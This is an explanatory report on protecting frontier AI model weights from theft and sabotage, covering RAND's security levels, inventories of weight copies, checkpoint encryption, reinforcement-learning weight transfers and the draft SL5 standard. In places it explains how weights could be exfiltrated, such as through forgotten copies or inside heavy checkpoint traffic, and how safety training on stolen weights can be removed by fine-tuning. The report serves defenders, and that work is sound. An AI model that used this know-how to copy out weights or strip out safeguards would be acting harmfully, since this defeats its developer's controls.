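# Securing AI model weights across training clusters, checkpoints and global inference fleets

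## What model weights are, where they are copied, and what a security level promises

Model weight security means protecting the learned numbers inside an artificial intelligence (AI) model from theft, tampering and loss. Most of its tools, such as encryption, access control, guarded buildings and vetted staff, are older than AI, but the weights are an unusual thing to protect. A frontier model, meaning one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day, costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, yet its weights form a file of only a few terabytes. Anyone who copies that file can run the model, and the owner has to run it on thousands of machines at once to earn the money back.

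### Weights, training and inference

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which are programs that pass data through many layers of connected units. A weight is a number that sets the strength of one connection. During training, the developer feeds the network examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights toward better values whenever the output is wrong.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the main stages. Pre-training, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators. Accelerators are chips, such as GPUs and TPUs, that do the model's arithmetic and hold the weights in their memory. Post-training then refines the model, partly by further training on narrower data (fine-tuning) and partly by rewarding good answers.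 Throughout both stages, the developer saves the model's state at intervals as a checkpoint, so that a hardware failure does not erase weeks of work. A checkpoint contains the weights and often the training algorithm's working numbers, and a late checkpoint is very nearly the finished model.

Running the trained model to answer requests is called inference. A large model needs more memory than one accelerator has, so the operator splits the weights across several. A complete copy of the model, loaded and ready to serve, is called a replica, and all the machines that serve one model make up its inference fleet. Customers send and receive text, usually through an application programming interface (API), but never receive the weights.

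### What a thief gets

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organization RAND, lists only two things that a thief needs besides the weights, which are computing power for inference and the model's architecture. RAND estimated that inference cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words) for the models of that time. The architecture, which is the layout of the network before training, is a small piece of information that many engineers know, and a thief might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. The thief does not need the training data, the research staff or the months of accelerator time that went into producing the weights. Serving millions of users would require the thief to have an inference fleet, but a state or a large criminal group that wants the model for its own use needs far less computing power.

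Someone who steals a model's weights can bypass or remove the owner's safeguards. Some safeguards are outside the weights, such as filters on requests and answers, account limits, and staff who watch for abuse, and these don't apply to a stolen copy. Post-training also teaches the model itself to refuse some requests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, users can undo safety training in models with publicly available weights by fine-tuning them on harmful examples. Techniques to prevent this exist, but it is uncertain how well they work against real attackers. There is little reason to expect a stolen model to resist such fine-tuning any better.

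It is hard to say how often model weights have been stolen or leaked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. RAND counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the best of its time, citing press accounts about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. National security experts told RAND that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so the lack of a public theft case is weak evidence that none has occurred.

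### How weights differ from other secrets

The size of the weights is the owner's main advantage in protecting them. A password fits on a sticky note, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a research insight can leak in a brief conversation or from a glimpse of a screen, but nobody can memorize a terabyte. Still, a terabyte is small by data center standards, and it crosses a ten-gigabit-per-second line in under a quarter of an hour. Size therefore helps only if somebody restricts or watches what leaves, for instance with an egress limit, an enforced cap on outgoing data. A thief also may not need every byte. RAND noted that versions with only four bits per weight still perform decently, and advised defenders to treat the file as at least ten times smaller than it is.

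A model's owner can encrypt its weights on disk and on the network, but the accelerator has to multiply the actual numbers, so the weights must be unencrypted during computation. A model in service therefore has its weights exposed in memory day and night, whereas a company can keep most of its secret documents encrypted until someone needs one. For this reason, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a draft standard for the strictest level of protection, calls for tamper protection around the compute cores and memory that hold unencrypted data during computation. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) reports rankings from leaders in industry, government and civil society, in which hardware protection for weights and other components in use came fourth in importance among all the field's tasks.

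An owner can make a stolen password worthless by changing it, but there is no equivalent for stolen weights. Even if the owner retires the model or trains a new one, the thief's copy keeps working. Its commercial value fades over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best downloadable models less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a stolen model's lead over freely available models may not last long. Any harm done with it during that year cannot be undone, which is why most of the effort goes into preventing theft and comparatively little into recovering from it.

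### The five security levels

Most discussion of weight security uses a scale that RAND proposed in 2024. The scale defines each security level (SL) by the strongest class of attacker that a system at that level should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks |
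| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the world's few most capable states |

RAND also drew up a benchmark for each level, listing the minimum measures a system at that level would need. The researchers collected 38 ways of stealing weights, asked experts how feasible each would be for each class of attacker, and generally placed a countermeasure at the lowest level whose attacker could plausibly carry out the attack it counters. The levels are cumulative, and they get expensive quickly. SL3 requires two independent layers of defense, SL4 requires four, and SL5 requires eight. Each layer should hold even if an attacker has defeated everything else.

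A security level therefore reflects expert judgment about likely outcomes. By definition, a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart the attacker specified for its level, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. RAND describes the benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The 32 experts its researchers interviewed largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more at higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Because of this disagreement, a claim to have reached SL4 or SL5 deserves more scrutiny than a claim to have reached SL2.

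Thiergart and colleagues describe the SL5 adversary as comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years on the operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time. In *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with some much lower. The estimate was informal because companies did not publish such figures. The SL5 Task Force, the cross-industry nonprofit behind the draft standard, wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

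### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers distinguish three aims. Confidentiality means nobody reads or copies the weights without permission. Integrity means nobody alters them, or the data and software that shape them, without permission. Availability means the model works when its users need it. Thiergart and colleagues name all three as objectives, whereas the 2024 benchmarks deal with threats to confidentiality, namely theft, copying and mimicry of weights. Some of the measures in the benchmarks also make tampering harder, but meeting a benchmark level does not guarantee protection against sabotage.

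Sabotage may become a bigger worry than theft. Thiergart argued that if two countries have equally good models, neither gains much by stealing from the other, but the incentive to damage the other's work rises steeply, especially once AI does much of the research on new AI. Even a slow, hidden degradation could then make the victim lose its position in the race. The argument depends on the race being close and on AI research speeding itself up. If one developer is clearly ahead, theft remains the more obvious temptation.

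The aims conflict in practice. A backup in another city protects the owner from fire and sabotage, but it also gives a thief one more place to try. The conflict is more severe with encryption keys. Many organizations keep an emergency route to their keys, and experts warned RAND that staff with this "break glass" access, some of whom work in legal or administrative departments, can be easier to attack than the main system. The SL5 benchmark therefore forbids any means of recovering a key, so losing a key means losing the weights it protects. It also bars engineers from plugging an outside device into the isolated network, even to fix a critical failure in a live service.

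Keeping weights secret can also make their integrity harder to protect. Researchers checking whether someone has planted a hidden flaw in a model would like to examine its weights freely. But RAND observed that much popular software for debugging and interpretability (the study of how a model works inside) needs full access to the weights, which RAND's SL3 rules do not allow on ordinary connected systems.

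### The least protected copy

An attacker needs only one usable copy of a model's weights, whether from primary storage or a forgotten disk, so the model is only as safe as its least protected copy. If nine sites meet SL4 and a tenth meets SL2, the model has SL2 protection.

RAND lists additional, less secure copies among its 38 routes to theft. These may be deliberate, such as backups or a research team's working copy, or leftovers, such as old checkpoints or a forgotten temporary file. The precedents come from ordinary data security. A thief stole a laptop containing records on 17.5 million people from an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Attackers reached Uber's user data through backups that the company kept in a less secure environment than its live service. Better protection of the main databases would not have prevented either theft.

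More copies also increase the risk of a leak. As an illustration, if 20 separately run sites each have a 1 percent chance of leaking their copy in a given year, and those chances are independent, the probability of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. Real copies are not fully independent. A thousand replicas behind the same software share the same flaws, so adding another hundred changes the odds only a little, whereas a single copy with a different operator, staff and software introduces new flaws. The number of separately managed places that hold the weights is therefore a better guide to risk than the number of replicas.

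Commercial service increases that number. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in accelerator memory, notes that inference has to spread across rented accelerators, shared data centers and distant regions, and that the same weights stay in place unchanged through millions of requests. Anthropic has deliberately divided its computing among Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others, according to an analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*. This protects the company from a shortage at any one supplier, but it also makes the security of its models depend on several suppliers' staff and systems. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) argues that the attacker's main advantage is the enormous number of calls users expect to make each day, because each call sends data out of a system that can read the weights.

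Model weights become harder to protect as a model moves from training to deployment. During training, they sit in one large cluster or a few, where outsiders have little reason to need access, but checkpoints accumulate in storage. When the run ends, researchers want the weights for fine-tuning and testing, so more people and research servers get access. The company's own staff and AI agents begin to use the model, which adds network connections. At launch, the operator sends the weights to data centers in several regions, some owned by cloud companies whose technicians have physical access to the machines, and loads them into replicas that serve requests from the public internet. Smaller and customized versions follow, each retaining much of the original's ability. Then a government agency or a bank asks to run the model in its own building, where the developer doesn't choose the guards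 or the network. By then the weights may be in dozens of places, most of which aren't protected by the training cluster's security.

The benchmark for SL5, the strictest level, keeps weights on a completely isolated network except for production use. RAND wrote that serving customers at that level would need further research, probably including special tamper-resistant hardware, and Thiergart listed whether inference could continue at SL5 at all as an open question. The 2026 draft standard largely avoids this problem. It covers model development, training and internal use on a network with no outside connections, with each group of systems that can read the weights inside one building. It is meant mainly for a company close to automating AI research, and Thiergart and colleagues expect a model to be worth more to such a company when used internally than when offered to customers. A developer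 that still depends on selling access has to build data centers hardened specifically for inference or accept weaker protection for the models it sells.

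## Counting the copies of a frontier model

A model is only as safe as its least protected copy, so a developer has to know where every copy is before deciding how to protect any of them. NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, covers this in an entry reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *CM-12 Information Location*. Under this entry, an organization should document where a given kind of information is, which machines store and process it, who can use those machines, and any change of location. This is harder than it sounds for model weights, because serving software automatically makes extra copies to save time.

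### An invented developer

Developers don't publish inventories of their model copies, so this section uses an invented company as its example. The company's figures are round numbers, chosen to be plausible for a large developer in 2026.

| Quantity | Invented figure | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2 trillion | |
| Weights as served | 2 TB | One byte per parameter |
| Training checkpoint | 28 TB | 14 bytes per parameter |
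| Replica | 16 accelerators | 125 GB of weights on each |
| Inference fleet | 160,000 accelerators | 10,000 replicas |
| Sites | 20 regions on three clouds | 500 replicas per region on average |
| Outgoing text | 2 TB a day | 100 GB per region per day on average |

The checkpoint is 14 times the size of the served weights because training needs more numbers per parameter, at higher precision. A common setup saves a two-byte working copy of each weight, a four-byte precise copy, and two four-byte running averages that the training algorithm uses to calculate its next adjustment. A thief who only wants to run the model can keep only the two-byte weights, which take up 4 TB, and round them to one byte each.

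Public figures suggest that 2 TB is realistic for the weights, if slightly low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) refers to "multi-terabyte model weights". Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) assume about 1 TB in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*. A commenter on their post cited Elon Musk's statements that Grok 3 and Grok 4 have 3 trillion parameters and that Grok 5 will have 6 trillion. At four to eight bits per parameter, those models would take up 1.5 to 6 TB.

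Text traffic is harder to estimate, because companies usually report all the tokens they process, including customers' input. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day, counting two bytes per token. The same commenter put OpenAI's API at 8.64 trillion tokens a day in October 2025 and guessed that a tenth of such traffic is output, which works out at 1.7 TB. Google's API was processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute by October 2026, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). On the same assumptions, that is about 9 TB of output a day, spread over all the models Google offers there. The invented developer's 2 TB is therefore close to the figure for OpenAI's API in October 2025. Google's traffic had grown 40 percent in three months, so any such figure goes out of date quickly.

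The fleet is moderate in size by current standards. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a financial newsletter from Cape Fear Advisors, mentions a reported deal giving Anthropic up to a million Google chips, though such deals also cover training and other models. The number of regions is the least certain figure. Anthropic sells its main models directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, each of which has dozens of cloud regions, so 20 regions in total is modest. But a cloud can sell a model in one region and forward the requests to another, so a list of sales regions may overstate how many places hold the weights.

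### Where the copies are

The table covers the usual places. A model registry is the catalogue of approved model versions from which deployment software fetches the weights.

| Place | Who can reach the copy | How long it lasts | Encrypted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory | Serving software, its administrators, anyone with low-level or physical access to the hardware | As long as the replica runs | No |
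| Host memory (the server's main memory) | The same people, and other privileged software on the server | Until the server restarts or needs the space | Usually not |
| Local disk cache | Server administrators and repair staff | Until someone deletes it | Often, but the running server has the key |
| Checkpoint storage | Training engineers, researchers, automated jobs | Months or years | Normally |
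| Model registry | Release engineers and deployment software | The life of the model | Normally |
| Transfer between sites | Deployment software and staging servers | Minutes or hours, longer for staging files | It should be |
| Evaluation cluster | Researchers and testers | Days if planned well, often much longer | On disk, but not while running |
| Backup | A few storage administrators | Years | It should be |
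| Retired disk | Repair, transport and disposal staff | Until someone wipes or destroys it | Only if the disk was encrypted in use |

For each encrypted copy, an inventory needs to record who holds the key and which accounts can have the file decrypted. Disk encryption protects against someone who steals the disk, but not against an account with permission to read the file, because the storage system decrypts the data for that account. Data in accelerator memory lacks even that protection. *CloakLM* points out that current confidential computing on GPUs controls who may read the memory but leaves its contents unencrypted.

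The 10,000 replicas are only some of the copies. The weights typically pass from regional storage to a local disk and then through host memory on their way to an accelerator, and each stage can keep a copy. ServerlessLLM, a research system for starting models quickly, deliberately stores checkpoints at several levels on each server, according to *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026). The copy in host memory is easier to overlook. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that after a server first read a model's files, the operating system kept them in its page cache, spare memory used to speed up repeated reads.

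Suppose the invented developer has eight accelerators per server, so each replica occupies two servers and each server needs half the weights, or 1 TB. The test servers in *InstantInfer* (2026) had 2 TB of host memory each, which is ample room to keep that half in memory after loading. If every server keeps its half in host memory and on disk as well as on its accelerators, the 10,000 replicas hold 30,000 complete copies.

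Some copies may be on machines that have never served the model, because several systems place weights ahead of demand. WarmServe loads models onto idle GPUs when it predicts that customers will need them, and *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey, describes HydraServe, which distributes copies across servers in advance so that they can load in parallel. A list of the machines currently answering requests would miss those copies.

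### Making the inventory

Reviewing 30,000 copies one by one is impossible and unnecessary. Five hundred replicas in a region can share one entry if they have the same software, administrators and keys, and a machine-generated list can record the individual replicas. The hypothetical developer would then have 20 entries for its regions and perhaps half a dozen more for checkpoints, the registry, evaluation clusters and backups. Each entry should list the model version, the site and its operator, every person and program that can read the weights, who holds the key, why the copy exists and when it will be deleted. An entry without a deletion date or a named owner is a warning sign.

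The most reliable way to fill in the entries is to trace the weights from the training run onward. The developer lists every program that reads the weights, along with what each one writes and where. The developer then adds the programs that read those outputs, and repeats this until no new ones turn up. This finds the staging servers and caches that people forget when asked to name their copies from memory.

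The developer then has to search for copies that the tracing missed. Searching for files with the same digital fingerprint as the original can miss copies, because splitting the weights across servers, converting them or encrypting them changes the fingerprint. *InstantInfer* notes, for example, that ServerlessLLM needs the weights in its own format, with a separate conversion for each way of splitting the model across accelerators. It is better to also search by size, since few other things in a company occupy hundreds of gigabytes, and to compare the results with storage bills and transfer logs.

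A separate list of controls from RAND calls for a central inventory of production models, which is too narrow because most of the copies people lose track of are outside production. The developer also needs an inventory for every model it still cares about. Anthropic's catalogue of Claude models had 19 entries in February 2026, and the company still offered older commercial models on all three big clouds. Smaller versions derived from a model also need their own entries.

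### Does RAND's advice to centralize still work?

In its 2024 report, RAND advised developers to keep all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems with controlled access, and called this a prerequisite for many other protections. The advice gets stricter with each security level. At SL2, researchers may still make their own copies if the developer either blocks copies that break the security rules or regularly searches for them. At SL3, the weights may be stored in only a small number of centrally managed places, at most 20 people may be able to copy them, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve each copy.

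"Small number" makes more sense as a limit on the number of places that hold the weights, and on who can create new ones, than as a limit on copies, which no large commercial service could meet. The hypothetical developer could keep one registry, let only its deployment software copy from it, and apply the same settings in all 20 regions. An executive can't approve every replica that starts when traffic rises, but RAND allows advance approval of a fixed number of copies, so an executive could approve up to 600 replicas in a given region until a given date. Anthropic reports two controls of this kind. A second employee must approve requests for access to weights, and technical rules block anyone from writing them to storage outside the company's security perimeter.

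The three clouds are a bigger obstacle than the 10,000 replicas. Each cloud has its own accounts, logs and technicians, and the developer can manage only its own side of them. RAND's SL3 benchmark allows cloud storage on dedicated machines and networks but bars any third-party service from having access to the weights. Whether a cloud operator that owns the hardware meets that condition depends on which protections are in place, and the inventory can only record them.

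The draft SL5 standard is even further away. If its single-building rule applied to public serving, the invented developer would need at least 20 Weight Enclaves, the standard's term for the isolated networks that hold the weights. Thiergart and colleagues also require encrypted physical media for transfers that exceed an enclave's limit on outgoing data, so sending each new model to 20 regions could require 20 courier deliveries.

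### Which copies can go

Many copies are not needed for the live service. The developer can delete evaluation copies when the tests end, staging files when a transfer finishes, and old checkpoints once researchers have chosen which to keep. Keeping 50 checkpoints would take up 1.4 petabytes (PB). Researchers who only need answers from a model can send requests to a shared service instead of loading their own copy.

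The copies in accelerator memory have to stay, because removing one means serving fewer customers. The master copy and at least one backup also have to stay. One stored copy per region is a reasonable minimum. A region without one could fetch the weights from elsewhere after a failure, but a broken network link would then stop it from recovering.

Local disk caches and leftover copies in host memory are harder to judge, since they affect only how quickly a replica starts, and the evidence on how much they help is mixed. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* found that loading the weights took only 5 to 11 percent of the startup time. If that held for the invented developer, and loading took three times as long without a local cache, startup would take 10 to 22 percent longer. But *Inference for Reasoning Models* found that loading took most of the startup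 time. A small 16 GB model started in about 11 seconds when its files were already in host memory, and took about 18 times as long after the researchers cleared them.

Storage speed probably explains the difference. The disks in the slower test delivered at most 130 megabytes a second, and at that speed a server would need more than two hours to load its 1 TB. At 10 gigabytes a second, it would need 100 seconds. A developer with fast regional storage and steady traffic can therefore do without most local caches. The main reason to keep some is the risk of a power failure, after which all 500 replicas in a region would read 2 TB each, or 1 PB in total, from the same store.

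*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes another option, a cluster-wide memory pool in which all running instances load from a single cached copy. Startup takes about 320 seconds. This removes many copies from host memory, but every machine in the cluster can reach the shared copy, so a flaw in the pool's access rules would matter more than a flaw on one server.

### How forgotten copies turn up in an audit

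Weight files can remain on a server's disk after the model is retired or the server is moved to other work. An auditor can usually find these forgotten caches by identifying the servers that hold very large weight files and asking about each one that isn't running the model. Systems that load models ahead of demand will cause some false alarms.

Old checkpoints often have weaker permissions than the finished model because researchers created the storage before anyone knew how capable the model would be. A long access list is a sign of this problem. If 20 accounts can read the final weights but 400 can read a checkpoint from the last week of training, restricting the final weights achieves very little. Accidental exposures have involved more data than the invented developer's whole checkpoint. RAND cites a 2023 press report that Microsoft's AI researchers had accidentally exposed 38 TB of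 confidential data.

Moving between suppliers also leaves copies behind. Engineers keep the old copy for a few weeks in case the new site fails, and then nobody has the job of deleting it. Such moves can come at short notice. According to SpaceX's stock market filing, quoted by the blogger Willison (2026), either side can end Anthropic's rental of computing capacity on 90 days' notice. In an audit, an abandoned copy looks like storage that is on every bill but hasn't been read for months. Interrupted uploads are harder to see, since some cloud storage keeps the fragments without showing them in the ordinary file list. The fragments show up as a gap between the amount of data billed and the total size of the listed files. If the developer alone controls the encryption key and no other copy uses it, destroying the key is quicker than confirming deletion on another company's disks.

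If the hypothetical developer has 20,000 servers, each with one disk that holds weights, and 1 percent of those disks fail each year, about 200 failed disks would leave its sites annually, each with up to half the model on it. Every serial number in the repair records should also be in the destruction records.

An audit may find nothing simply because the search was poor. The developer can test the search by hiding harmless files of the right size and format in a few unlikely places, including some converted or encrypted files, and counting how many the auditors find.

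## Protecting weights and checkpoints in training clusters

The hypothetical developer's training run writes thousands of 28 TB checkpoints. Most exist for a few hours and nobody looks at them, but a thief needs only one from late in the run.

### Why training saves its state so often

In conventional training, each accelerator needs results from the others before it can continue, so a single failure stops the whole job, which then restarts from the last checkpoint. When Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model in 2024, its cluster of 16,384 GPUs had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, about one every three hours, according to *MoFa* (2025). *Agora* (2026) attributes most of them to faulty GPUs or memory.

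Larger clusters fail more often because they have more parts. *MCCL* (2026) estimates that even if each link between a network card and a switch lasted five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would probably have its first failure from these links alone within half an hour. In Meta's more recent experience at that scale, something fails every 18 minutes and a full restart takes up to 10 minutes, which leaves as little as 8 minutes for training (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, 2026).

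*FFTrainer* (2025) divides the cost of failures into time spent saving, time spent recovering, and work lost since the last save. Saving more often increases the first and reduces the last. *SPARe* (2026) gives a formula for the interval that keeps the job running for the largest share of the time:

T = S + √(S² + 2S(F + R))

Here S is the time a save takes, F the average time between failures and R the restart time. If a save takes 2 minutes, a restart takes 10 and something fails every three hours, the best interval is about 30 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, it drops to about 13.

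If the invented developer saves a 28 TB checkpoint every 30 minutes, it writes about 1.3 PB a day before deleting anything. If it saves one every 13 minutes, it writes about 3.1 PB a day. This traffic makes theft hard to notice. Even at the 30-minute interval, the 4 TB of weights that a thief needs from a checkpoint are only 0.3 percent of the normal daily traffic between the cluster and its storage. An alarm based on volume would therefore have to be on the storage system's other connections, which should carry almost no traffic.

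Newer training methods rely less on stored checkpoints. Salpekar and colleagues divide the cluster into 10 to 20 replicas, each with thousands of GPUs and a full copy of the training state. When one fails, the others continue, and the failed replica later copies the current state from a healthy replica's main memory. This raised useful training time from 44 to 80 percent. Meta still writes a checkpoint to storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes, but needs it only if the whole system goes down. The method creates a security risk because every healthy replica sends the complete model on request. A server posing as a recovering replica could request it, so these requests need the same authentication as reads from storage.

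### Protecting one checkpoint

Common security standards do not adequately cover integrity and access control for checkpoints, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026). The foundation recommends treating checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system. The invented developer could apply this to one of its 28 TB checkpoints as follows.

Many machines write each checkpoint together. If 8,000 accelerators share one copy of the training state, each saves its own 3.5 GB piece, called a shard, and a small index called a manifest lists all the shards. Sharding speeds up saving but offers little protection, since the account that restarts the job can read every shard. A crash halfway through a save also leaves behind thousands of shards that no manifest lists, and a cleanup program that only looks for expired checkpoints will miss them.

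Each server should encrypt its checkpoint shards before sending them to storage, so that the storage system and its administrators handle only encrypted data. Modern processors encrypt several gigabytes a second, so this adds little time to the save. Every checkpoint should have its own key, so that a thief who steals one key can decrypt only one checkpoint.

Deciding who can use that key is harder. A job that fails overnight can't wait for two people to approve a restart, so the training servers have to be able to get the key automatically. The key service can limit automatic access to servers that belong to the same job and can prove which software they are running. Any other access should require approval from two people. Thiergart and colleagues call for two-person approval of sensitive operations on protected models and their keys, and suggest enforcing it by splitting a key so that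 neither person can use it alone. The key service also has to be very reliable, because no job can restart from storage while the service is down.

To protect integrity, the job computes a digital fingerprint of each shard and signs a manifest of the fingerprints. The manifest should also include the step number and the fingerprint of the previous checkpoint. Otherwise, an attacker could substitute an older checkpoint with a valid signature and undo days of training without being noticed.

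A signature shows only that nobody changed the checkpoint after the job saved it. During a run on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues recorded 37 interruptions from numerical errors, including cases where a chip returned wrong results without reporting a fault. In one case, 32 consecutive parameters out of 2 trillion jumped by more than ten million. That checkpoint would still have passed a signature check. Meta's engineers detected such damage by evaluating the model. They also built a version of training that gives identical checkpoints on every healthy server, so a server whose checkpoint differs can be identified as faulty. The same comparison might expose some kinds of sabotage, unless the attacker has also altered the reference servers.

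These investigations took between several hours and several days, so a developer that keeps only the latest few checkpoints may find that all of them contain the damage. If the invented developer keeps the last six, plus one a day for the previous two weeks and one a week before that, it will have about 31 at the end of a 90-day run. They take up less than 0.9 PB, compared with 121 PB for all 4,320.

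Deleting the other 4,289 has to be automatic. The developer first destroys the key, which makes any stray copy of the encrypted shards useless, and then deletes the shards to free the space. To verify the deletion, the developer checks that the key service no longer supplies the key, that no backup of the key exists, and that the storage system's used space has fallen by 28 TB. If it has fallen by less, a snapshot or a second copy usually still exists.

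A few checkpoints become release candidates. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, recommends that a person give final approval before a model goes into production, mainly to prevent the accidental release of a wrong or unapproved version. At this point the developer should also remove the training algorithm's working numbers, which reduces the file from 28 TB to 4 TB, then round the weights to produce the 2 TB version it will serve. The 4 TB intermediate file is easy to forget and just as valuable to a thief. The developer should sign the 2 TB version and encrypt it under a new key, so that the deployment systems never need access to the training keys.

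### When a partly trained model needs full protection

The weights are worthless random numbers at the start of training, but by the end a checkpoint is worth as much as the product. The draft SL5 standard applies to "covered models", those that pass capability thresholds chosen by the developer, so in principle protection could get stricter as the model improves.

Developers learn about a model's abilities late. A developer that saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes and tests the model once a week will save 336 checkpoints between tests. Test scores for a pre-training checkpoint also understate what a thief could get from it, because the thief could do the post-training that brings out many of its skills. The checkpoint has not been trained to refuse harmful requests either, so the thief would have no refusal training to undo. Full protection should therefore start well before the model reaches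 a capability threshold, at the latest when the developer's forecasts suggest that it could do so before the next test.

Protecting the whole run from the first day is simpler than adding protection later. Changing permissions on a storage system that hundreds of people already use is slow and error-prone, and the developer has to build the stricter system for later checkpoints anyway. Integrity protection has to start on the first day because tampering with an early checkpoint can affect everything trained from it. The main argument for waiting is that researchers work faster with open access early in a run, when they are still fixing problems. A developer can meet much of that need with smaller experimental models that stay well below any threshold.

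### Reinforcement learning sends the weights out repeatedly

Much of post-training now uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training algorithm reinforces behavior that scores well. Generating the attempts is inference, so developers usually run it on separate machines, called rollout machines. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes a cycle in which the rollout machines send text and scores to the trainer, which sends back new weights after one or more updates. In *WeightBridge* (2026), a software library for these transfers, the trainer sends weights after every round.

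Each rollout cluster therefore holds a complete and nearly current copy of the model. If the hypothetical developer's trainer sends 4 TB every five minutes, it transmits about 1.2 PB a day to each separate rollout site. Streaming weights to another site is normal operation here, though it would be cause for alarm in pre-training.

The transfers can be much smaller. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that RL changes weights in such small steps that most changes vanish when each weight is rounded to two bytes. The trainer needs to send only the weights that still differ after rounding. *SparseRL-Sync* cut transfers this way by a factor of 32 to 54, and by up to about 100 with compression, with exactly the same training results. At a factor of 100, the invented developer would send 40 GB per update, or 11.5 TB a day.

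This helps security less than the ratio suggests. A stolen update is of little use without the model it modifies, and the developer can cut the link's bandwidth a hundredfold. But a link with just enough bandwidth for 11.5 TB a day can still carry the full 4 TB in about eight hours. The developer therefore needs to check what the link carries as well as limit how much. For example, equipment at the boundary could accept only signed updates of the expected size at the expected time.

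Some methods also reduce the number of leftover copies. To work out what has changed, a trainer would normally keep a full copy of the previous version, and it may build another when converting weights to the format the rollout machines use. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) describes a system that avoids both copies. It was designed to save memory and time, but it also leaves fewer copies to inventory.

RL creates another risk when the model's tasks involve running code. This code should run on machines that don't hold the weights. *AReaL-DTE* lists several systems that already separate these machines for efficiency. The draft SL5 standard makes a similar separation for security, with experiments written by AI models run in confined environments away from the weights.

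### The network design in the draft SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force began in March 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes it as a project within the institute, a US nonprofit, led by Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner. It had about 40 members when Thiergart spoke about it that May. By March 2026, when it published version 0.1 of the standard, its technical track alone had 100. The task force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

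Version 0.1 is a preliminary draft, written as additions to the NIST SP 800-53 catalogue of controls. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. Its acknowledgements include OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, but the draft notes that this does not imply endorsement. Several important numbers are still missing, including the limit on how much data may leave a protected area.

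The design has two layers. The outer layer, the SL5 Network, has no connection to any outside network. It can include several data centers and offices, joined by encrypted links. Each link has at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers in series, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.

The inner layer is the Weight Enclaves, which contain every system that reads the weights directly, including those used for training, fine-tuning, inference and research on the model's internals. Only tested and signed code can run in an enclave, and nobody can write and run code interactively. Each enclave occupies a single facility and may not have a direct network connection to another enclave. Hardware limits how much data can leave, and larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media.

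The draft allows encrypted links between offices and data centers because researchers in offices send code and questions and get back results, which are tiny compared with the weights. It does not allow such links between enclaves because two enclaves that train together would have to exchange something close to the weights all day, and a limit on outgoing data could no longer protect the weights.

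Checkpoint storage also has to be inside the enclave with the training cluster, because checkpoints amount to 1.3 PB a day. The rollout machines for RL have to be there too, unless the developer can send data to a second enclave by courier.

### Training across several sites

Large developers are instead spreading training across buildings and data centers. Salpekar and colleagues write that a training cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs "inevitably" spans several buildings. Meta keeps each copy of the model inside one building where possible and exchanges gradients (the adjustments computed from each batch of data) between buildings at every training step, about every 20 seconds. Guo and Tomlinson describe Microsoft's network of dedicated fiber-optic cables, which lets data centers in different places train one model together. They warn that attackers can target such connections to intercept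 or alter the traffic.

The severity of the conflict depends partly on what "facility" means. The draft mentions encrypted connections between buildings, which would have to run through hardened, alarmed conduits. It does not specify how much physical separation an enclave needs. A design like Meta's might be acceptable if a campus can count as one facility, but if an enclave has to fit in one building, the largest current training runs could not take place at SL5.

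Thiergart and colleagues suggest that sites in different cities could run distributed RL and exchange gradients once a day on physical media, though they call the idea speculative. Each site would train on its own for a day, record the change in its weights, and send it by courier. The sites would then combine the changes and continue from a common model.

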